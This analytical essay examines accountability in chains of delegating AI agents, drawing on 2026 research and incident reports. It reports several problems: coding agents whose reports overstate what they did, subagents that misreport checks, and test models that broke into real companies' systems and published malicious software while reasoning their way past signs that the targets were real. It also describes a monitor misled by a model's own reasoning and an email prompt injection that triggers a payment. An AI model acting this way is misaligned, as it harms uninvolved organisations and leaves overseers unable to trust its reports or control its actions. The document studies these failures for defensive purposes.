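An orchestrator usually judges a subagent by its report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of the agents' actions and found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. This category is broader than false completion, which *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) defines as an accepted report that later observations contradict.

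A separate collection contained 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved, though the work was often real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, an error that checking the tests would not have revealed.

These reports went to people, so they don't show how often subagents mislead orchestrators. But one case involved a subagent and an orchestrator. A user's audio wasn't playing, and the subagent suggested that a certain component might not be receiving sound. The orchestrator's final report stated as fact that the component produced silence. Sun and colleagues' experiment showed the opposite change, with requirements growing weaker as they were passed down the chain.

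An orchestrator could check its subagents' reports, but it would need the right records and questions. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent of them. It caught 87 per cent when they gave it a more detailed procedure based on the types of error they had seen. Both methods used the full record of the agent's work, whereas a subagent may send its orchestrator only a final answer.

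Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how an orchestrator does when it relies on a subagent's summary instead of reading the evidence itself (*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*). They asked questions about a folder of documents that included some false records, which a careful reader could spot. Claude Opus 5 accepted the false account in 1 of 180 cases when it read the folder itself, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, accepted it in 136. When Opus 5 relied on Haiku's summary, it accepted the false account in 75 cases. When it relied on a summary from another copy of Opus 5, it never accepted the false account.

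Opus 5, the orchestrator, noticed the signs of falsity every time it read the records itself. Haiku's summaries mentioned these signs in 96 cases, and Opus 5 still accepted the false account in 21 of them (22 per cent). When the summaries left the signs out, it accepted the false account in 54 of 84 cases (64 per cent). The missing warnings therefore probably explain much of the damage from delegation, but the orchestrator also gave too little weight to some of the warnings it received. The researchers had removed its access to the files, so it couldn't check the records as it might in ordinary use. With some other kinds of false record, the orchestrator did so badly alone that delegating made little difference.

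Asking another subagent to check the work doesn't always help. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes an agent that edited an untrusted program and checked it safely, without running it. The orchestrator then asked a second agent to verify the result. The second agent ran the program, presented this as a stronger check and approved the work. The orchestrator adopted its report, although the record contradicted the claim that the check was safe. The program turned out to be harmless.

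A subagent's honesty may also depend on its instructions. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complies when instructed in a system prompt to say something it knows is false. Orchestrators also write instructions for subagents, so one that pressed a subagent for good news might get a false report.

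Software can test some work without relying on the agent's report. The system in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) converts programs from one programming language to another, and it runs a separate check whenever an agent reports that it has finished. Its designers still had to plan for agents that ignore the problems the check finds and report success again. Such a test would not have helped the sales manager, because the chart was correct.

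### Finding the agent and the step that failed

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether AI can automatically work out where a team of agents went wrong. They collected logs of failed tasks, and human experts marked the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The best methods they tried identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

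Their collection, Who&When, contains 184 logs, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Software designed the teams in 126 of them, and people designed the team in the other 58. The table gives the original paper's step scores, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports them, and newer results from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

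| Logs | Right step, 2025 | Right step, August 2026 | Right agent, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams designed by software | 25.5% | 55.2% | 71.2% |
| Teams designed by people | 8.8% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

Another method identified the right agent in 72.4 per cent of the logs from the human-designed team. Automatic attribution has improved a lot in a year, but for that team it still misses the decisive step about seven times in ten.

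Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because each log involves only about four to six agents but many more steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one model named the right agent in about 60 per cent of the logs from the team designed by people, but the right step in only 7 per cent. It often picked the right agent for the wrong reason. A developer who relied on that answer might replace the agent without fixing the fault.

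Scores on newer benchmarks vary widely. *ReCast* (2026) found the right step 84 per cent of the time on one, but scored only 36 and 27 per cent on the two parts of TraceElephant, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced. Some of the variation may come from how researchers built the tests. If decisive mistakes tend to occur at a certain point in the logs, a method can score well just by guessing that point. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore counts only the improvement over such guesses. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the largest collection, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 logs. Its creators planted the errors, so they know where each failure began, but planted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own.

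There may also be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. In the sales report, the orchestrator weakened the ban, the analysis subagent dropped what was left of it, and the charting subagent sent the figures out. A different choice by any of them could have prevented the disclosure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several expert views of the cause. This seems more realistic, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to fix or who should pay.

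Any method also needs a log that contains the mistake. OpenAI's system gives the developer a record of which agent created which, but the messages between agents are encrypted. If the sales report had been produced on that system, the developer could have seen the charting subagent send the figures out, but probably not that its instructions had never mentioned the ban.

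## Security tests in which models were told the targets were simulated

The charting subagent in the sales example leaked the figures because nobody had told it not to use an outside service. A delegate can also do harm because its instructions contain false information. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models in security tests had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet.

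In these tests, the model was the delegate and had to decide how far to trust its principal's account of its surroundings, whereas a patient or client has to decide how far to trust a delegate. Any harm from a mistake fell on organisations that had never heard of the test.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers run them to find out how well a model can hack before they release it, so they leave off the safeguards that would normally block such work.

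Anthropic describes four incidents in an assessment it published in September 2026. In each, Anthropic supplied a model and a prompt, an outside contractor called Irregular supplied the test environment, and the model worked there alone for 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Who was affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't quit | An outside party, and one person whose details the model read | The model reached its length limit |
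| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | That company and its users | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | One company whose system the model entered | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise led the model to a public software library | The owners of 15 systems that installed its malicious software, including a security company whose database it then entered | Time ran out |

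In three of the four, the model turned to outside systems after failing with its intended target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work because of an error in Anthropic's software. Anthropic later replayed part of the research model's run and gave it an approved way to abandon a broken exercise. The model always used it within four turns of losing its target. In the original chain, the models received a briefing but had no working way to report that the job had become impossible.

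### Who had checked the isolation

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of past tests, which revealed the open connection.

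Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its contractor, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was available unintentionally, and promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers. It also says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, which may be how the misunderstanding arose. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. In November, Irregular's chief executive said that the isolation controls had not been configured (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

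Anthropic stated in its prompts that the tests were isolated, apparently without verifying it. Similarly, the lawyers in the Lacey case filed citations that each thought a colleague had checked. Irregular normally checked that its fictional company names didn't belong to anyone, but it missed a little-known website.

Nobody caught the problem while the tests were running either. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and only afterwards. Irregular points out that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in, and that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity anyway. It traces the issue to a single scenario, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario.

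### A configuration error, or a model that ignored the evidence

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The prompt said there was no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a model could arguably mistake a real company for a fictional one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise concludes that the environment accidentally misled the model, which believed it. Irregular says its own incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have broken into the real website.

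Anthropic revised its explanation in September. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but said the error had exposed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model noted that if the internet was real, publishing its software would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the output to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence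 that the systems were real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model's output described it as real or possibly real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model went ahead with the plan about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of replays. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative 22 per cent of the time.

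Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real, but because the name matched and the model could reach the site, it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and that it had authority to act there. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run with extra information.

| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
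| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A mistaken belief that the target was simulated can't explain this incident. The model's behavior changed greatly when its authority was clearly limited, but hardly at all when it was given more proof that the company was real. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

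The research model initially looked better because it stopped on its own, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But in replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is also evidence against blaming the configuration alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model still took unauthorised actions there.

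Both accounts can be true, since a sealed environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents and a more careful model would have stopped sooner. But the evidence about the models comes from a handful of runs, and most of it comes from their own developer. Anthropic's revised judgment is easier to believe than its first because it is less flattering to its products. Anthropic also hired METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate with wide access to records and staff.

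Anthropic calls the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment, because the models pursued only their assigned task and never tried to hide what they did. It also attributes part of the problem to its own release decision, which it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because employees found that version more usable.

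### An error that travelled back up

Anthropic's first account went wrong partly because it relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading, and its tools for examining the model's internal activity found only weak hints of unstated doubt.

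Mythos 5 repeated the false statement from Anthropic's prompt in its reasoning, and this misled one of the programs Anthropic used to monitor the model. When the program could read in the reasoning that everything was simulated, it flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the program flagged about 50 per cent.

### How far a model should believe its briefing

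A delegate often can't confirm for itself that a database is only a copy or that an account belongs to the user, so it has to believe some of what it is told to be of much use. But if it trusts its briefing completely, it will act on every error in the briefing, and those errors can affect strangers.

A sensible compromise is to require more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5 per cent, then gave a lower figure of 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was going ahead anyway. Even if 5 per cent had been correct, a model that attacked at those odds would hit a real target once in every 20 attempts on average, and contractors run thousands of these simulations.

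A model may also misjudge how likely a target is to be simulated. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models therefore tend to assume a simulation when they are unsure. Such a model resembles Jøsang's traveller, who relies on a town's reputation for honesty without knowing anything about the man she asks. The assumption is often right in training, but that is no evidence about the particular system the model has reached.

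The people writing the briefing can also word it so that its errors are less dangerous. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, a model that has been told it has no access may conclude that whatever it reaches must be simulated. An instruction not to access the internet would still limit what the model is authorized to do. Anthropic also wants testers to list the permitted targets in every prompt and, before they start, to verify that the test environment is isolated and confirm that the exercise has a solution.

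An instruction is useful only if the model keeps following it. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to access, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier.

Newer models seem more cautious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models did so only after concluding that the setting was simulated. This time they were right, so the results may not predict how they would behave on the real internet.

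### What Meta and Google disclosed

Irregular had also tested models for Meta and Google, and both companies confirmed break-ins.

| Developer | Confirmed publicly | Organisations entered | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July and 9 September | At least four | Detailed reports and the record of the Mythos 5 run |
| Meta | 5 August | One | A brief statement |
| Google | 18 September | Three | A brief statement, after a newspaper report |

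Meta's spokesperson told CNN that the cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Information reported that the model had also made changes to the other company's internal systems (cited in The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

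Google's incidents happened in May, in an exercise where the fictional company again shared its name with a real one. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped after detecting that it had entered real companies' systems, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly took no information. If so, it behaved better than Opus 4.7 did in a similar situation. But Anthropic's first account of its own models was also reassuring, and a closer look at the records contradicted it.

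Irregular says it told the companies in late July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed the incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the contractor refused in August to say whether other clients were affected. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the separate announcements made one supplier's problem look like four AI companies losing control of their models. The correction is fair, though it leaves out how differently the models behaved. It also shows how much the industry depended on one contractor. As with DigiNotar, one company's failure exposed people who had no dealings with it.

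### Remedies and the European inquiry

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out without its review. Anthropic began helping them repair the damage and says it has since notified everyone affected. Its reports don't mention compensation. Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which avoids a dispute with Irregular but doesn't settle who would owe what in court. An organisation that sued in the United States might do better to allege negligence than hacking, because the CFAA covers intentional access and neither Anthropic nor Irregular meant to enter anyone's systems.

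In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected "misconfigurations" as an excuse when the stakes are so high, and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies. It could open formal investigations that month, although *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites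 Bloomberg as reporting that the decision may be delayed until January. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that such tests fall under its exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to describe a security test before release. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and these tests reached real companies. The developers could reply that this exception is about deliberate trials outside a simulated environment, and that they never intended one. If the Commission accepted that argument, the Act could exempt a developer that wrongly assumed its test was isolated, but not one that took precautions and deliberately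 tested on the open internet.

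## Proposals for keeping authority and accountability traceable

After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic asked outside testers to list the permitted targets in every prompt. But a model can fail to follow that list or leave it out when delegating the work. Several researchers therefore want to attach permissions and responsibilities to a task in a form that software can check at each handover.

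The broadest proposal is a Google DeepMind framework for chains in which people and AI agents delegate to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on research into human organisations and suggests additions to software that agents already use, but reports no tests of the framework.

### Orders that nobody questions

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without scrutiny once they accept someone's authority. For example, an office worker told to book a meeting room doesn't usually ask what the meeting is for. In an AI model, safety training and the developer's standing instructions set the limits of the zone, and the model complies with anything inside them.

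In a long chain, a slightly wrong instruction can pass through every agent because each one finds it acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues call such an agent an "unthinking router". They want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but doubtful in context, and then to challenge the sender or ask a person to confirm it.

They expect agents to find this difficult. In aviation and medicine, junior staff sometimes keep quiet about a mistake because of the gap in rank, and a model trained to follow instructions may be just as reluctant to challenge an orchestrator. The gap also causes errors when senior staff overestimate what junior staff know and tell them too little.

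The charting subagent in the sales example had this second problem. Its instructions asked for a bar chart and contained nothing odd to challenge. A careful agent might still have guessed that a board's sales figures were confidential and asked before uploading them. But the security tests suggest that noticing a problem isn't enough, since Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing its software might be a real attack and then published it anyway.

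Asking too many questions also causes problems, because people who are constantly asked for confirmation start approving requests without checking them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to ask more often when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This requires each agent to know the stakes, which are often left out of the instructions at a handover.

### Liability firebreaks

A user can't reasonably audit the tenth agent in a chain. To keep someone accountable for that agent, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain that the parties agree on in advance by contract. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user against its subagents, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

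The first option is a form of what Alfano calls vouching. It also matches agency law, under which a manager who appoints a subagent answers for the subagent's mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principle along the whole chain. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake costs A money, then A claims compensation from B, and B claims it from C. A doesn't need to know that C exists.

An AI agent has no money, so a company or person has to guarantee its promises. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up a deposit before starting work and lose it if they fail, with insurers covering people against other losses. Someone would still have to fund the deposit and pay the premiums. A company that takes on open-ended liability will presumably charge for it, and many users may choose a cheaper agent without that protection. Tomašev and colleagues fear that expensive checks in general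 could similarly make safety a luxury, and they call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

A company that doesn't want the liability can have its agent stop and ask the user. The question may be about a subagent she has never heard of, and if she says yes, she has authorised a step she couldn't assess. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn against putting people into a chain just to absorb liability for outcomes they don't control. Whether a firebreak avoids this depends on what the user sees when the agent asks. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and consider "Allow this action?" inadequate. They would show her the exact action, the data involved and what prompted the request, and let her narrow the permission instead of just accepting or refusing it.

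### A permission that travels with the task

Many agents work through a user's own account, so the service may be unable to tell that an agent is acting. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that an agent should never impersonate a user. It should have its own identity and act only under a delegation from a user, so that a service can tell who is acting and for whom. This would address one of Amazon's complaints about Meta's Muse, that it doesn't identify itself, though Amazon might still refuse it access.

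A permission token can carry both names. It is a small file that an agent presents whenever it wants to use some data or a tool, and it states what the agent may do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building such tokens on existing formats, one of which is the macaroon, published in 2014. A macaroon works roughly like this:

1. The service that guards the data creates the token and computes a signature for it, using a secret key that only the service knows.
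2. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, such as "read only". The holder's software computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction, and passes on only the new one.
3. When an agent presents the token, the service starts from its secret key and repeats the calculation for each restriction in order. It accepts the token only if the result matches the signature and the request obeys every restriction.

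An agent can add restrictions to a token but can't remove them, because removing one would require the earlier signature, which the agent can't work out from the new one. This enforces attenuation, the rule that each handover may narrow permissions but never widen them, even if the agent misbehaves. The service also has to confirm that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it, because otherwise a thief could use a stolen token.

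Suppose the sales manager had issued a token like this for her board report. Each row shows the token after one handover.

| Handover | Parties named | Data it may read | Where the data may go | Valid until | Handovers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to orchestrator | Manager and orchestrator | All of last quarter's sales | Company systems | Wednesday evening | 2 |
| Orchestrator to analysis subagent | The same, plus the analysis subagent | Last quarter's sales by region | Company systems | Tuesday evening | 1 |
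| Analysis subagent to charting subagent | The same, plus the charting subagent | Regional totals | The folder for the board report | Tuesday noon | 0 |

The charting subagent now tries to send the totals to an online charting service. The program that handles outgoing web requests checks the token, finds that the data may go only to the report's folder, and refuses. The subagent can draw a plainer chart itself or ask for wider permission. Neither the analysis subagent nor the orchestrator can grant it, because their own tokens don't allow outside services either. The request has to go to the manager. She had asked the agents to check with her before using an outside service, and now they have to, even though nobody passed that instruction on.

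The last column is a depth limit. If every agent created three subagents, a limit of two levels would allow 12 subagents in total and a limit of four would allow 120. Website certificates can carry a similar limit, which TURKTRUST in effect left out of two certificates by mistake. Tomašev and colleagues would also require agents to have separate permission to pass on their permissions, since an agent can be good at a task without being able to judge which other agents are trustworthy. This builds Jøsang's distinction between functional and referral trust into the software. An agent without that judgment would need an outside verifier to approve the handover.

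### Where narrower permissions fall short

A token protects only the places where something checks it. If the company's database had required the token but its web connection hadn't, the charting subagent could have read the totals legitimately and then uploaded them. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put the check. A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but the agent may find a way around it. A check at the database or payment service is hard to avoid, but it can often identify only the credential the agent used, not the task.

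They illustrate the danger with a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in her inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary, and the subagent, which holds a valid credential, pays. The payment service can verify the subagent's identity, but can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment. A token derived from the user's request would not have authorised the payment. But if the subagent also has a standing permission to make payments, the token helps only if the payment service requires it.

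Someone also has to turn the manager's sentences into entries in the table. This is easy for "the figures must not leave the company", but an instruction such as "summarise and send the report" leaves out the recipient. If a model chooses the wrong recipient when it creates the first token, software will enforce the wrong permission at every later step in the chain.

Attenuation also limits each token separately, not what several agents can do together. Suppose an orchestrator may spend £500 and gives each of three subagents a limit of £500. No token allows more spending than the one above it, but the subagents can spend £1,500 between them unless something keeps a running total. Access to information can add up in the same way. An assistant with permission to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. The two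 main unsolved problems that Surapani and colleagues name in their review are limiting such combinations and checking each action at the moment an agent takes it.

A token can also outlast the task it was for. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system cancel tokens along the whole chain as soon as an agent behaves suspiciously. Ibrahim and Li instead keep a live record of who has delegated what to whom, and check it at every request. They treat each delegation as a contract term with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". Deleting one delegation should cut off every agent below it, including subagents that would otherwise keep running after someone stopped the orchestrator. This seems well suited to a single company, but it may be harder across several, since they would all have to consult the same record or keep their own records in sync.

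### Signed mandates for purchases

When an agent spends money, a seller or payment company needs evidence that the customer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, provides this through mandates, which are digitally signed statements that an agent may spend money on someone's behalf. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the budget in a mandate caps what the customer can lose, and the signature makes it hard for her to deny later that she gave permission. They also list what AP2 lacks, including a way to check the quality of the work, a way to hold back payment until each stage is complete, and a built-in way to recover money afterwards.

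*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for confirming the agent's identity and the customer's authorisation at checkout. A mandate shows the seller whether the customer agreed, but it doesn't settle whether the seller has to deal with her agent, which is what Amazon and Perplexity are disputing.

### What exists and what is only proposed

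Much of the basic machinery is already in use, but the parts that would preserve a whole chain mostly are not.

| Measure | Status in 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user in another | In wide use | The purpose of the task, and usually the full chain |
| Cloud companies' permissions for agents | In use | The person an agent is acting for and what she delegated |
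| Signed purchase mandates | Published by Google, with related schemes from card networks | Whether the purchase was a good one |
| Tokens that carry the whole chain | Early proposals | An agreed way to describe tasks |
| Liability firebreaks | Proposed | Who stands behind the agent's promise |

OAuth tokens were not designed for repeated delegation. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a developer whose coding agent hands a job to a ticketing agent. Showing that the second agent ultimately acts for the developer would take several nested tokens, and nobody can change their contents after they are issued. A typical OAuth permission might be "read files", without specifying which task the files are for or who may see the result.

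Tomašev and colleagues find similar gaps in two newer standards. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools, but they say it gives an agent either full use of a tool or none, with no built-in read-only option. Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies exchange tasks, has no standard place for a chain of signatures, and an agent can mark a task as complete without anyone checking it.

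### Records of the whole chain

An auditor who investigates a failure needs more than a list of actions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, identify five requirements:

- what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it;
- the context, including retries, refusals and approvals;
- enough facts to decide whether the agent broke a rule;
- the chain of parties responsible;
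- protection against anyone changing the record unnoticed.

They give the example of an office agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a rule blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent reworded the email, or that a person approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the rule. Similarly, if agents need approval before they use a tool but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent complied, however many events it contains.

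For the last requirement, Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit the log without leaving a trace. At the next, the system allows new entries but no deletions. Above that, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At the highest level, the system also signs the entries, and outsiders can verify them without relying on whoever runs the system. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, so it would have benefited from the higher levels.

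Such records need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program called Aegis that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. But it records only the agent that made the call and the session, not everyone further up the chain.

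Tomašev and colleagues would fill this gap with signed reports. Each agent checks its subagent's work, signs a report on it, and passes the report up the chain with any from further down. In their example, a report marks a subtask as complete and gives it a quality score of 0.87. The agent at the top can't inspect the subagent at the bottom, so it relies on the agent in between to judge the work. They suggest that a third party certify that agent's ability to do this. The signature proves who gave the score and that nobody has altered it, but the score may still be too high.

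Nian and colleagues describe a method that can preserve some evidence without a log, by hiding a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In another test, where the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it scored only 22 to 24 per cent, but other methods scored at most about 4 per cent. The signal can reveal which agent wrote a passage, but not who authorised it.

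### What developers tell their models about relayed instructions

Until such tokens are common, an agent often has to decide for itself how to treat a message such as "the manager has approved this". The companies that train the models have written rules relevant to that decision.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses in training, recognises three kinds of principal for a Claude model: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with it, and users. A party's role in the conversation determines which kind it is, even if the party is software. A Claude model that directs others is therefore an operator or user for those subagents. What the subagents send back counts as "conversational inputs", like a document or a search result, and Claude should treat any instructions in such material as information, not as commands.

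The direction of a relayed approval therefore matters. If the charting subagent tells the orchestrator that the manager has approved an outside service, the orchestrator has only a report, which may be wrong. If the orchestrator tells the subagent the same thing, the subagent has more reason to accept it because the orchestrator is one of its principals. But the orchestrator may also be mistaken, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would not treat its message as proof that the manager approved the service.

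Askell and colleagues are stricter about a similar case, in which a user's message includes text that claims to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Unless the claim is verified in some way, they think Claude would be right to be wary of giving the text more trust than it gives the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious, since it would follow that request from a user anyway. In a chain of delegation, this would mean asking for better evidence of a relayed approval than of a relayed ban. That seems sensible, because obeying a false ban usually does less harm than acting on a false approval. The constitution also contains a form of attenuation, since an operator can extend a user's permissions, but not beyond the operator's own.

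OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's equivalent document. Under its central "Chain of Command", every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, but neither developers nor users can override the hard safety rules. An approval relayed by another agent presumably has authority only if it comes from one of those parties, which the receiving model may be unable to confirm. The guidance on incomplete instructions would help in that situation, since it tells the model to fill in the details while controlling side effects, for instance by preferring reversible actions.

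Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The rules also depend entirely on the model's judgment, whereas a service that checks a token can refuse a request even when the model has misjudged it.

### Dividing accountability by formula

If a record does recover the whole chain, someone still has to decide how much each party answers for. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, offers a formula for this. Each handover has a delegation degree between 0 and 1. At 0, the agent only makes recommendations, and at 1 it acts without any review. In a chain of k agents with degrees a₁ to aₖ, the accountability weight of agent j is

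wⱼ = a₁ × a₂ × … × aⱼ × (1 − aⱼ₊₁)

and the last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. In other words, each agent answers for the control that reached it and that it didn't pass on. With degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are:

| Agent | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
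| Total | | 0.90 |

Sun states as a lemma that the weights always sum to 1, but here they sum to 0.90. The terms in the proof should cancel to leave the first degree, a₁, but Sun has 1. The missing 0.10 is the share of control that the first delegator kept, and the formula has no weight for that party. This omission is serious because the first delegator started the chain. Adding a weight of 1 − a₁ for this party would make the weights sum to 1. Sun's wording also numbers the degrees differently from the formula, so two auditors could enter the same chain in different ways.

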